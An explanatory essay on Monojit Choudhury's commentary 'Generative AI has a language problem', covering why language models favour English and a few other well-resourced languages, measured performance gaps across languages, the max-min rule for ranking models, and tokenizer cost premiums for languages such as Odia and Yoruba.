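# Monojit Choudhury's "Generative AI has a language problem": the argument and the evidence

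## What is the commentary, and why do language models favour some languages?

"Generative AI has a language problem" is a two-page commentary published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023. Its author, Monojit Choudhury, is a researcher in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. The commentary is about large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables them to answer questions, translate and write. Choudhury argues that these models work far better in English and a few other well-documented languages than in the rest. He attributes this to the dominance of a small group of European languages in the training data, the text from which the models learn.

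This account relies on an article from Choudhury's university, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, not on the commentary's full text. The article, *Microsoft scientist brings tech acumen and a focus on more inclusive LLMs* (2024), quotes one sentence of the commentary and otherwise reports what Choudhury told the university.

After a doctorate in computer science at the Indian Institute of Technology, Kharagpur, Choudhury joined Microsoft Research, expecting to spend only a short time in industry, but he stayed at Microsoft for nearly 15 years. His MBZUAI faculty page lists him as a principal researcher at Microsoft Research India from 2009 to 2022 and then, until 2023, as a scientist at Microsoft Turing, a group that built AI models for products such as Word. At Microsoft he saw GPT-4 months before OpenAI released it to the public in 2023. His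 team tested how well it recognised toxic text when given few or no examples. On one dataset, he told MBZUAI, GPT-4 agreed with human judges 90% of the time. He thought the model was right in half of the remaining cases and that the other half were truly ambiguous. When he moved on to languages other than English, he found much more to improve. Because he was using the same model, a general weakness of the technology cannot explain the difference.

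In a Brookings Institution commentary published the same year, *How language gaps constrain generative AI development*, Ta and Turner Lee (2023) also traced unequal access to generative AI to the languages used on the internet.

### How a model learns from the web

An LLM learns a language from text, not from programmed rules. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token, often a piece of a word, that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to make the actual next token more probable. After an enormous number of adjustments, these numbers reflect spelling, grammar and a good deal of what the text was about. A pattern that appears only a few dozen times has very little effect on them compared with one that recurs millions of times. Some of what a model learns from one language carries over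 to others, particularly similar ones, and its ability in a language with hardly any text depends almost wholly on this transfer.

Most training text comes from the web. Common Crawl, an organisation that archives web pages, describes its data as a primary source for many LLMs, and in December 2024 it acknowledged that this data had always leaned towards English. *BYOL*, a 2026 paper by Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues from Microsoft's AI for Good lab, reports that about twenty languages supply some 90% of Common Crawl's text. The imbalance is not fading by itself. English accounts for 49.5% of websites in August 2026, up from 49.2% a year earlier, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*. Collections designed to be multilingual are less lopsided but still uneven. *Promoting health equity through linguistic justice* reports that English,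 Chinese, French and Spanish together make up about 70% of ROOTS, a training corpus of 46 languages.

A language with more speakers does not always have more training text. In Choudhury's example, Japanese has about 130 million speakers and Hindi nearly 350 million, yet developers have far more material for training a model in Japanese. He attributes this to "historical and economic factors", in MBZUAI's paraphrase, without going into them.

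Bengali has roughly 285 million speakers, nearly 4% of humanity, and a literary history of more than 1,400 years, but Roy and Roy (2026), in *Structural Silence*, put its share of web content below 0.5%. They attribute this to the economics of producing content, the concentration of the technology industry in English-speaking places, and a lack of sustained institutional investment in Bengali material online. They do not think internet access is the main reason, but their figures suggest that it matters, since only 36.5% of people in rural Bangladesh use the internet. They also describe a feedback loop in which more text makes for a better model, a better model attracts users and research money, and these lead to more text.

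Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, put more emphasis on the historical explanation. They scored 7,613 languages on "vitality", which combines the number of first-language speakers with how securely a language passes from parents to children, and "digitality", which combines its presence in Common Crawl, Wikipedia and several archives of data and models. Javanese, with more than 69 million speakers, has a minimal presence on the platforms that matter for training, while Icelandic, with about 320,000, has a disproportionately large one. About 27% of languages scored above the median for vitality but below it for digitality. These "Invisible Giants" cluster in Africa, South and Southeast Asia and the Indigenous regions of the Americas. Khanna and Li interpret this pattern as a continuation of colonial hierarchies.

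The pattern fits that reading, but it would also fit a simpler explanation based on poverty, late electrification and schooling in a second language. These all overlap with colonial history, so a map cannot distinguish between the two explanations. The word "giants" is also an overstatement, because the median is a low threshold. Khanna and Li write of some 2,000 such languages with millions of speakers, but only a few hundred languages in the world have even one million.

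### What it means for a representation to be biased

In a sentence that MBZUAI quotes from the commentary, Choudhury writes that the dominance of European languages in Latin and Cyrillic script has produced LLMs with "syntactic, semantic and orthographic representations that are strongly biased towards these languages". A representation is the pattern of numbers that stands for a word or a sentence while the model processes it. Choudhury is therefore claiming that one group of languages has shaped the model's internal workings, and that the model has to process other languages with those same workings.

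Syntax is the way a language arranges words. For example, English puts the verb before its object, Hindi puts it after, and some languages mark a negative twice. Choudhury co-wrote *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) while at Microsoft. The paper looks for structures that would be rare in a model's training data. Using a database of 192 grammatical features, each with several possible values, it finds that 549 of the 1,139 values occur only in languages with limited data or none. Some of this is expected, because there are far more data-poor languages and some values are rare, but close to half of the recorded values are still absent from the languages on which the field builds its systems.

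The effect on performance is harder to isolate. Joshi and colleagues point to Amharic and Arabic, both Semitic languages. Amharic has nine of the neglected features and Arabic has none. When an earlier multilingual system had to match English sentences with their translations, its error rate was 60.7% in Amharic and 7.8% in Arabic. Yet the same system did worst in Breton, with an error rate of 83.5%, although Breton has only seven of the features. Breton has few speakers, about 210,000, and little text, and being an Indo-European language written in Latin script did not make up for that.

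Semantic bias concerns meaning, including the facts that a model can retrieve. *Beneath the Surface of Consistency* (2024) tested whether models that answer a question correctly in one language also do so in another, and found the most overlap between languages that share a script. A fact available in a Cyrillic-script language was also available in a Latin-script one about 40 to 60% of the time, but the reverse held only 10 to 20% of the time. The simplest explanation is that models can retrieve several times as many facts in Latin-script languages. For example, if a model can retrieve 400 facts in Latin-script languages and 100 in Cyrillic-script ones, with 50 in common, then half of the Cyrillic facts are also available in Latin script, but only one in eight of the Latin facts is available in Cyrillic. This is in slight tension with Choudhury's sentence, which puts both scripts on the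 favoured side.

The evidence on orthography, or writing, comes from inside the models. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) examines how an LLM chooses the script of its output. It identifies a small set of attention heads, components that pass information between positions in a text, late in the model's chain of processing. Altering as few as five of them was enough to switch the output to another script, and the same heads had this effect across unrelated languages. Writing in a non-Latin script depended on compact mechanisms like this, whereas the ability to write in Latin script was spread more widely through the model. Latin script therefore looks like the default, while other scripts seem to need a special mechanism. That need not make the answers worse, so this is evidence for the bias Choudhury describes but not yet for any harm to users.

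Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, which suggests that the bias comes from something they share. Fukui (2026), in *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, put questions about the world's writing systems to four families of models from American and Chinese developers. All four gave the same wrong answer on 172 items, and their patterns of error correlated at 0.85 to 0.98, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. Fukui attributes this to the models' shared training text, which is the most likely explanation, though developers also copy one another's methods. Fukui also surveyed digital support for 300 writing systems, from keyboards to machine translation, and rated only 29 as fully served.

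### Counting the data: six classes of languages

Choudhury had helped to measure the imbalance three years before the commentary, in a study by Joshi and colleagues that sorted languages by how much labelled and unlabelled data they had. Labelled data is text or speech to which people have added the answers for some task, such as a translation or a mark on every personal name. The study measured it by counting the datasets in the catalogues of the Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC) and the European Language Resources Association (ELRA). Unlabelled data is plain text, which the study measured by the number of Wikipedia pages. Each labelled dataset counted as one whatever its size, on the grounds that tasks differ too much in how much data they need. A translation system needs millions of examples, while a question-answering system can manage with about 100,000.

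The paper opens with a riddle about two unnamed national languages, which turn out to be Dutch and Somali. They have broadly similar numbers of speakers, 29 million for Dutch and 18 million for Somali. But the two catalogues held 69 resources with Dutch data and 2 with Somali, and Wikipedia had about 2 million articles in Dutch and 5,500 in Somali.

Sorting all the languages in this way gave six classes:

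| Class | Name | Examples | Languages | Share of those counted | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 88.17% | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | Cherokee, Bhojpuri | 222 | 8.93% | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | Zulu, Irish | 19 | 0.76% | 300 million |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | Indonesian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.13% | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | The Underdogs | Russian, Dutch | 18 | 0.72% | 1.6 billion |
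| 5 | The Winners | English, Japanese | 7 | 0.28% | 2.5 billion |

The percentages are of the 2,485 languages counted, not of the world's roughly 7,000. Most of the uncounted languages probably have no data either, which would make the true share of class 0 even higher. The seven languages at the other end of the scale have 2.5 billion speakers, so a developer who supports only those reaches a third of the speakers in the table.

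Class 4 languages have nearly as much plain text as class 5 languages but fewer labelled datasets. The slides for *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity in the NLP world* (2020) put Hindi in class 4. Choudhury's comparison of Japanese with Hindi is therefore a mild contrast, since both are among the 25 languages with the most resources in the count. The slides also put Bengali in class 4, but a chart in the paper puts it in class 3, so the boundaries between classes are not exact.

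Researchers' attention followed the same order. When Joshi and colleagues ranked languages by how often papers at the field's main conference mention them, class 5 languages had an average rank of about 3 and class 0 languages about 725. They also foresaw that the new way of training, in which models learn from plain text and need fewer labelled datasets, would help class 3 languages, which have plenty of text but few labels. It would not help class 0 languages, which have neither.

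All of this describes 2020, and the use of Wikipedia has since drawn criticism. The 2025 thesis *Natural language processing for African languages* argues that the size of a language's Wikipedia is often a poor guide to how much text exists in that language, and proposes using Common Crawl instead. Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, supports this argument. It reached class 3 in 2020, but an automated program had written most of its Wikipedia.

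Zamir and colleagues made a newer count in roughly the same way. They note that the six classes predate LLMs, and they sort more than 1,000 languages by the number of words in FineWeb2, a cleaned collection of web text in languages other than English. A language with more than 100 billion words counts as high-resource, one with 2 to 100 billion as mid-resource, and one with 5 million to 2 billion as low-resource. They consider it infeasible for now to build a language with fewer than 5 million words into a model directly. A language with many speakers can still have very little text, as Saraiki does, though millions of people speak it in Pakistan.

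The word counts in *FineWeb2* (2025) also update Choudhury's example. Japanese has 331 billion words, and only Russian and Mandarin have more. Polish and Dutch, with 73 and 75 billion, are among the ten languages with the most words in the collection, but Hindi is not.

The number of languages with a moderate amount of data may have grown since 2020. *DCAD-2000* (2025), another web collection, covers 2,282 languages and rates 155 of them, about 7%, as high- or medium-resource. In the 2020 classification, classes 3 to 5 together held 53 languages, or 2%. The two counts use different criteria, so the difference between them does not measure growth. In both, more than 90% of languages fall outside these better-resourced groups.

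## How much worse do models work in other languages, and what do averages hide?

When Choudhury's commentary appeared, most tests of generative models were in English. *MEGA* (Ahuja, Diddee and colleagues, 2023) made the first broad comparison across languages that year. The team, most of whom worked at Microsoft, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and BLOOMZ, an open multilingual model, on 16 datasets covering 70 languages.

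In one of the tasks, natural language inference, the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing would give about 33% accuracy. GPT-3.5-Turbo got 76.2% of the items right in English but only 49.1% in Urdu. Its accuracy on the Urdu items rose to 54% when the team first translated them into English with Bing's translator. The same step helped GPT-4 more on a Burmese task, choosing the right ending for a short story, where its score rose from 77.6% to 93.2%.

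Translating a story does not change the reasoning that the task requires, so the 15.6 points that GPT-4 gained are a rough measure of how much its difficulty reading Burmese, rather than its reasoning, had lowered its score. The Urdu result is harder to interpret, because translation closed only 4.9 of the 27.1 points between Urdu and English. Translation errors probably explain some of the rest. The Urdu items were originally translated from English, so each had been translated twice, and a small change of wording can mean that a conclusion no longer follows.

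Translation helped most in languages with little data and made little difference in well-resourced ones. But it requires a translation system for the language, and Bing's translator supported only 29 of the 44 languages in one summarisation dataset.

The technology of the time could handle these languages better than GPT-4 did. TULRv6, an older kind of model that had learned the inference task from English examples alone, averaged 88.8% across that test's languages, against 75.4% for GPT-4. Some failures were easy to fix. GPT-3.5-Turbo often replied that it did not understand Quechua or Haitian Creole when the examples in its prompt were in English, but almost never did so when the examples were in the same language as the question.

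GPT-4 could describe most of the datasets from memory, which suggests that its training data included the test questions. Ahuja and colleagues think the true gap might therefore be wider than the one they measured. That follows only if training on the questions raised the non-English scores more than the English ones, which they did not test. The datasets also contain hardly any African or Indigenous American languages, which is a clearer reason to expect a wider gap.

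### The gap in 2026

The leading commercial models have since closed most of the gap in the languages for which scores exist. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page of documentation for software developers, lists results on a translated version of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. Each figure is a percentage of the same model's score in English. Claude Fable 5.2, the company's leading model of late 2026, reaches 99.2% in Swahili and 98.5% in Yoruba. The edition of Anthropic's *multilingual support* that covered the company's models of 2025 had much lower figures. Opus is a large model and Haiku a small, cheap one:

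| Language | Opus 4 (older) | Opus 5.5 (newer) | Haiku 3.5 (older) | Haiku 5.5 (newer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 98.0% | 99.3% | 94.6% | 98.1% |
| Hindi | 96.7% | 99.2% | 80.1% | 96.6% |
| Bengali | 95.2% | 98.6% | 72.9% | 95.4% |
| Swahili | 89.5% | 98.3% | 64.7% | 94.0% |
| Yoruba | 78.9% | 96.3% | 46.1% | 87.0% |

The two editions use different translations of the exam, which may account for part of the improvement but is unlikely to explain a rise from 46% to 87%. The multiple-choice format also makes the gaps look smaller than they are, because a model that knew no Yoruba could still get a quarter of the answers right by guessing. The remaining gap is mostly in the small model, which a service for people with little money is likely to use.

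Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026), in *Language Equality has a Price*, used 14 dialogue games to test whether models can hold a conversation, which multiple-choice questions do not show. They ran the games in 30 languages, including all 24 official languages of the European Union. In one game, a model describes a word without using certain other words, and a second copy of the model tries to guess it. A program checks the rules and gives the model a score from 0 to 100, based on how often it finishes a game without breaking the rules and how well it plays.

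The nine models fell into two groups. In the commercial group, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 91.8 in English and 92.0 in Maltese, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.4 and 75.6. The other seven are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and each did worst in either Irish or Maltese. Google's Gemma-4 scored 50.6 in English and 16.9 in Irish, and Mistral-Large-3, from the French company Mistral, scored 54.6 in English and 12.3 in Maltese. Among the open-weight models, scores rose with the amount of web text in a language (a correlation of 0.72). The two commercial models showed no such relationship.

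Hakimov and colleagues conclude that parity between languages is achievable, but not from public web text alone. The scores support the claim that parity is achievable for European languages. The claim that public web text is not enough is a guess about how the two companies reached parity, which better transfer from one language to another could also explain. Small differences in the scores mean little because each model played only once in each language, and native speakers checked the game files in only six languages. GPT-5.4's worst result was 74.1 in Romanian, a language with far more text than Maltese, so a fault in the Romanian files is a more likely cause than a weakness in Romanian.

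Models do not always do best in English either. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees* (Moskvina, Montero and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on short puzzles in 12 languages. In one puzzle, the model reads that "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary" and has to say whether Mary deceived Lucy. GPT-4o was right 94% of the time in Spanish, 92% in Catalan and 82% in English. DeepSeek-V3 scored 93% in Italian and 75% in English, while Grok-3 scored about the same in Spanish, Italian and English. Native speakers scored between 94% and 98% in every language and beat the models in almost all of them.

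All three models did worst in Japanese, scoring 51 to 59% where guessing would give 50%. Japanese speakers got 98% of the puzzles right, so the puzzles themselves were sound. Moskvina and colleagues suggest that non-Latin script and limited data together explain the low scores in Japanese and Greek, but Japanese has more web text than almost any other language, so limited data cannot be the reason there. A language's resource class is therefore an imperfect guide to how well a model understands it. But the three models are now old and the puzzles all have much the same structure, so the ranking of languages may not hold for newer models or other tasks.

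Writing is harder to measure than reading. Katzy, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering*, had five models write code comments in English, Dutch, Polish, Greek and Chinese, and reviewed 12,500 of them by hand. They found up to 15.1 times as many linguistic errors outside English. The models were small and are now out of date, so that figure is of less lasting interest than the problems with automatic scoring. The scoring tools tended to overrate the non-English comments and often could not tell a correct comment from random noise, so developers who rely on them may not notice that their models write badly in, for example, Greek.

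Most languages have no test results. Anthropic's page shows results for 15 of the 42 languages in its exam. Hakimov and colleagues left out nearly all the languages of Africa and of South and Southeast Asia. MEGA covers 70 languages, the most of any of these studies, but that is 1% of the world's languages. The gap has narrowed in the official languages of Europe, in large Asian languages such as Hindi and Bengali, and in the two African languages on Anthropic's list. Nobody knows how far it has narrowed in the thousands of untested languages.

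Poor quality seems to influence which language people use. Daepp and Slaughter (2026), in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, analysed 686,722 conversations that regular users had with Microsoft's free Bing Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. They compared how often people used each language with the average score of 15 models on an exam in that language. Where the score was below about 65, people used the language less than a hundredth as often as English, even if it was as widely spoken as Arabic. Above that level, use rose with the score. Scores averaged 64.6 for the languages of Europe and the Americas, 58.1 for those of Asia and Oceania and 41.3 for the five African languages compared.

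Daepp and Slaughter do not claim that the low scores caused the low use. In most countries, particularly the poorest, people used the chatbot most often for schoolwork, and many African schools teach in English. Pupils at those schools might well have typed in English even if the chatbot had been good at Yoruba.

### What an average rewards

According to MBZUAI, Choudhury criticizes developers for ranking models by their average performance across languages. This encourages them to raise the average in the easiest way, by improving English and other high-resource languages and neglecting the rest. Suppose a test covers nine high-resource languages and Yoruba. Adding two points in each of the nine raises the average by 1.8 points. Yoruba alone would have to improve by 18 points to raise it as much.

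But an average does not always favour the languages that models handle best. It gives a point in Yoruba the same weight as a point in English, and a model that already scores 95% in English has little left to gain there. Choudhury told the university that developers would "likely see a greater return" from work on other languages. If that return came as higher test scores, it would already raise the average. His complaint therefore holds only where tests consist mainly of well-resourced languages, or where points in other languages take more work to gain because someone first has to find or create the data, though both conditions are common.

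Averages can also misrepresent how well models serve a particular language. In *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Hu, Vulić and Korhonen (2025) re-analysed 1,364 scores from MEGA. Haitian Creole ranked among the ten best-served languages by plain average, but it appeared in only one dataset, which was easy. When Hu and colleagues adjusted for the difficulty of each task, it dropped to 34th.

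They also found that GPT-4 scored higher than two older models, mBERT and mT5-Base, but less evenly across languages. They measured evenness by comparing each score with a typical model's score on the same task in the same language. A model that does as badly in Quechua as every other model therefore counts as fair to Quechua, though most people would not call that fair.

### The max-min rule

Two years before the commentary, Choudhury and Amit Deshpande, a colleague at Microsoft Research in India, proposed a different way of ranking models. In *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?* (2021), they ask how to choose between two models when each is better in some languages.

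Choosing between two models is easy when one does at least as well in every language and better in at least one, which economists call Pareto dominance. Ahuja and colleagues found that GPT-4 roughly Pareto-dominated GPT-3.5 on every dataset except the summarisation dataset. When neither model dominates, researchers usually compare their average scores across languages. Choudhury and Deshpande call this a utilitarian choice, because it adds up the benefits and ignores who receives them. They point out that researchers rarely defend it.

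Their own suggestion is the max-min rule, which is to choose the model whose score in its worst language is highest. If *s*(*m*, *l*) is the score of model *m* in language *l*, the rule selects the model that achieves

max over *m* of [ min over *l* of *s*(*m*, *l*) ].

The justification for the max-min rule comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst-off. Choudhury and Deshpande do not ask for equal scores because, while languages have such unequal amounts of data, a developer might have to accept a worse model overall to achieve equality. The rule allows a model to be much better in English than in Swahili, as long as no other available model scores higher in its worst language.

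They support this with a theorem from welfare economics. It concerns methods of choosing a model that respect Pareto dominance, treat all languages alike and do not depend on the scale of the scores. If such a method also always favours narrowing the gap between two languages when the rest stay the same, and random mixtures of models are allowed, its choice must satisfy the max-min rule. The condition about narrowing gaps is very strong. Under it, scores of 41 and 42 rank above scores of 40 and 90, although one language loses 48 points so that the other can gain one. Anyone who finds that trade absurd has a reason to reject the rule.

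A developer can also choose the max-min rule out of caution, without holding an egalitarian theory of justice. A developer who does not know which languages future users will need cannot know how much weight to give each one in an average. In the worst case, every user needs the language the model handles worst. The max-min rule picks the model that does best in that case.

Choudhury and Deshpande tried the rule on published results for four multilingual models from before the chatbot era. Part-of-speech tagging means labelling each word as a noun, a verb and so on, and entity recognition means finding the names of people, places and organisations.

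| Model | Tagging: average | Tagging: worst language | Entities: average | Entities: worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | 72.6 | 15.9 | 65.4 | 1.3 |
| MMTE | 72.3 | 43.1 | 58.3 | 3.9 |
| mBERT | 70.3 | 41.7 | 62.2 | 3.6 |
| XLM | 70.1 | 20.5 | 61.2 | 0.3 |

The rule works well on tagging. XLM-R has the best average, but it leads MMTE by only 0.3 points and is close to useless in its worst language. MMTE scores at least 43.1 in every language it was tested on. Few people who saw both the average and worst-language scores would choose XLM-R for a multilingual product.

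The rule gives a poor result on entity recognition. It again selects MMTE, whose average is 7.1 points lower than XLM-R's, because MMTE's lowest score is 3.9 rather than 1.3. A tool that scores 3.9 is no more useful than one that scores 1.3. The rule even ranks MMTE above mBERT, which has a much better average, because MMTE's lowest score is 0.3 points higher. Choudhury and Deshpande recommend comparing the second-worst languages when two models have the same lowest score. It would make sense to do this for near ties as well.

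For cases like this, they advise examining the outliers before applying any rule, and leaving out a language if, for example, its test data are unreliable. This is sensible but gives the developer a lot of discretion, because the language with the lowest score may have a faulty test or may be the one the rule should protect. Comparing models helps to distinguish these cases. In entity recognition, all four models had a lowest score below 4, which suggests a problem with the test. In tagging, two of the four stayed above 40 in every language, so XLM-R's low minimum looks like a real weakness of that model.

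The max-min rule also ignores the number of speakers. A language with a few thousand speakers can decide the ranking, while an improvement for hundreds of millions of Hindi speakers does not affect it unless Hindi is the lowest-scoring language. Choudhury and Deshpande reply that they treat each language as an entity rather than as a group of people. They argue that judging a model by its benefit to people would require measuring how useful it is to them, which test scores do not do. Speakers of some languages may need a predictive keyboard far more than a part-of-speech tagger.

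This explains why they left out speaker numbers but does not show that those numbers are irrelevant. But weighting by speakers also has a drawback. In the 2020 count by Joshi and colleagues, the 2,191 languages with the least data together had only about 13% of the speakers, so a developer could neglect nearly all of them with little effect on the weighted average.

The scores that Hakimov and colleagues published can be used to try the rule on 2026 models. GPT-5.4 beats the other eight in all 30 languages, so a developer who can afford it and does not mind a closed model can simply choose it. The rule matters to someone who wants to run a model on their own computers and has to choose between, say, Gemma-4 and Qwen3.6, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Gemma-4 has the higher average, 50.3 against 46.9, and does better in 19 of the 30 languages. But its lowest score is 16.9, against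 32.4 for Qwen3.6, so the max-min rule selects Qwen3.6.

Both models score lowest in Irish. Without Irish, the lowest scores are 34.7 for Qwen3.6 and 34.2 for Gemma-4, too close to rank the models from a single run. The choice therefore depends on whether the product has to work in Irish, but a developer couldn't learn that from the average or the lowest score. The full list of scores is more useful than either, but Hu and colleagues found that many multilingual benchmarks publish only averages.

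## Why can the same text cost more in one language than in another?

Companies that sell access to their models usually charge by the token, for both the text a customer sends and the text the model writes. With some of the most widely used models, a message in Odia, an Indian language, takes five times as many tokens as the same message in English, so an Odia speaker can pay more than an English speaker for an equally good answer.

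### How text becomes tokens

Before a model receives any text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens. Developers train the tokenizer separately from the model, usually by a method called byte-level byte-pair encoding. Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255, and the method starts with one token for each of these 256 values. It then finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large sample of text, merges the pair into a new token, and repeats. In English, "t" and "h" merge early and "th" and "e" soon afterwards, so "the" becomes a single token. Training stops when the list of tokens, called the vocabulary, reaches a size the developers have chosen. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens and GPT-4o's about 200,000.

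A sequence gets its own token only if it is frequent in the sample. A language that makes up a tiny part of the sample therefore gets few merges, and its words stay in small pieces. Many scripts also need more bytes per character. In the standard encoding, a plain Latin letter takes one byte, but a character in Bengali script or in Devanagari, the script of Hindi, takes three. The greeting *namaste* takes 7 bytes in Latin letters and 18 in Devanagari. The first merges for Hindi therefore only put single characters back together, and whole words need many more. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) found that GPT-4's tokenizer averaged only about one Devanagari character per token.

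If a text needs *P* times as many tokens as its English translation, it costs *P* times as much at a fixed price per token. The model's working window, the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once, also holds only 1/*P* as much of the text. Answers take longer too, because a model writes one token after another. In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) estimates that answers in Amharic take about seven times as long as in English under GPT-5's tokenizer. Somide calculated this from token counts rather than timing the model, and assumed that it produces tokens at the same speed in both languages.

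### What researchers measured in 2023

In *Do All Languages Cost the Same?*, Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2023) ran ChatGPT's tokenizer on sentences that professionals had translated into many languages. The sentences meant the same thing in each language, so a higher token count could not come from more content. Languages in Latin script needed the fewest tokens. Languages in Cyrillic came close, which fits Choudhury's view that LLMs favour both scripts, but Japanese came close too. Telugu and Georgian, which each have their own script, needed up to five times as many tokens as Latin-script languages.

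The extra tokens raised the price and also limited what people could do with the model. ChatGPT's context window held 4,096 tokens at the time, including the answer. In most tasks and languages, ChatGPT did better when the prompt contained at least one worked example, but prompts to summarise a news article in Telugu or Amharic usually had no room for one. Ahia and colleagues also found that costs tended to be higher for languages from less developed countries, with correlations of -0.41 to -0.60 between cost and the UN's Human Development Index. They matched each language to a single country, so this is only a rough guide to what its speakers can afford.

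### Is the training data to blame?

English dominates the text on which developers train tokenizers, but this imbalance does not fully explain why the same text takes more tokens in some languages than in others. Ahia and colleagues trained new tokenizers on translations of the same text, using one language for each script, so that every language had equal content. When they counted the tokens in that text, the counts still differed between languages, particularly when the vocabulary was small. Even a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens did not make them equal.

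Unequal data therefore cannot be the only cause. The number of bytes per character probably matters too, but it does not fully explain the difference either. Korean characters also take three bytes, yet small vocabularies worked about as well for Korean as for the Latin-script language. This may be because a Korean character represents a whole syllable, so three bytes encode more text.

A larger experiment suggests that developers' choices also matter. In *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, Arnett and Bergen (2025) trained about 7,000 tokenizers, each on one of 97 languages. They still found wide differences after controlling for the amount of data and vocabulary size. The differences became much smaller when they chose the best vocabulary size for each language. Letting tokens span the spaces between words, which most tokenizers don't allow, also reduced them.

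The training data also matters. In *The Invisible Language Tax*, Serval (2026) varied the share of French in a French and English training sample. French text needed about 1.8 times as many tokens as English when the sample contained no French, but only 1.17 times as many when it was 25% French. Raising the share from 25% to 75% reduced the French token count by only another 2.3% and increased the English count by 3.8%. A language can therefore be tokenized fairly efficiently without an equal share of the sample. But French and English use the same alphabet, and a developer covering a hundred languages could not give each one a quarter of the sample.

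### The audit of August 2026

In *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, Roy, Roy and Patel (2026) examined help for people learning to program. They wrote 120 items in English, from short error messages to longer explanations with code, and compared each item's token count with those of its translations. They used the tokenizers of GPT-4o, a commercial model, and two open-weight models, Qwen2.5 and Mistral-7B.

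| Language | GPT-4o: tokens relative to English | Qwen2.5 | Mistral-7B | English-equivalent content in GPT-4o's window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 128,000 tokens |
| Arabic | 1.44 | 1.70 | 3.86 | 89,000 |
| Bengali | 1.56 | 4.50 | 4.44 | 82,000 |
| Hindi | 1.72 | 4.86 | 5.20 | 74,000 |
| Tamil | 2.09 | 6.55 | 6.57 | 61,000 |
| Yoruba | 2.37 | 3.18 | 3.33 | 54,000 |

The last column is the window divided by the ratio. In Bengali, 128,000 divided by 1.56 is about 82,000, so roughly a third less of the earlier conversation fits in a tutoring program's window. The extra cost is very small for a single learner. At GPT-4o's price in May 2026, sending a thousand of these items cost 7 cents more in Bengali than in English. A school can avoid the bill by running Qwen2.5 or Mistral-7B on its own computers, but the ratio for those models is about 4.5, so answers are slower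 and take more memory.

Yoruba has the highest ratio under GPT-4o's tokenizer, although it uses Latin script. Roy and colleagues suggest that the marks it places above and below letters are rare in the tokenizer's training text. They had speakers check only the Bengali and Hindi translations and used machine translation for the other languages, so the Yoruba figure is less certain. It is probably not an overestimate, though, since Câmara measured 3.14 for Yoruba and 1.69 for Bengali in *Inherited Weights* (2026), using the same tokenizer on published translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

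Programming help also makes the ratios look smaller, because the translations keep names such as "TypeError" in English. Among the longer items, the Bengali ratio was 1.50 overall but 1.79 for those written mostly in Bengali script.

### Newer tokenizers

All three tokenizers in the audit date from 2023 or 2024, but a tokenizer can outlast the model it was made for. OpenAI's software assigns GPT-4o's tokenizer to GPT-5 too, and Arimbur and colleagues found that DeepSeek's V4 models have the same vocabulary as V3. They counted tokens in 2,009 translated sentences for each of 25 combinations of language and script from India. Sarvam is an Indian company that builds models for the country's languages. These are some of the ratios to English:

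| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | DeepSeek V3 and V4 | Sarvam-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 2.81 | 1.31 |
| Bengali | 5.90 | 1.72 | 2.03 | 1.21 |
| Tamil | 7.63 | 1.98 | 3.07 | 1.47 |
| Mizo (Latin script) | 1.96 | 1.81 | 1.95 | 1.78 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 5.58 | 1.43 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | 6.44 | 1.81 |

The Odia sentences and their script are the same in every column, so the fall from 12.48 to 1.43 must come from the tokenizers. Most of the extra cost in Odia is therefore avoidable. The gap that remains with Sarvam's tokenizer may partly reflect the properties of language and script that Ahia's team identified. Santali, which has its own script, became slightly more expensive relative to English between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, even though OpenAI doubled the size of its tokenizer's vocabulary.

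The same study compared Hindi in Devanagari with the same text in Latin letters, which many Indians use when they type. With GPT-4's tokenizer, the Latin version needed 40% as many tokens as the Devanagari version. At least for Hindi, this advantage has disappeared with two newer tokenizers. The Latin version needed 8% more tokens than the Devanagari version with GPT-4o's tokenizer and 23% more with Sarvam-30B's.

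Amharic shows a similar improvement with Gemma 4, one of Google's open-weight models. Somide measured a ratio of 2.47, against 7.36 with GPT-5's tokenizer. These are ratios of tokens per word, which are hard to compare between languages but sound for comparing two tokenizers on the same language.

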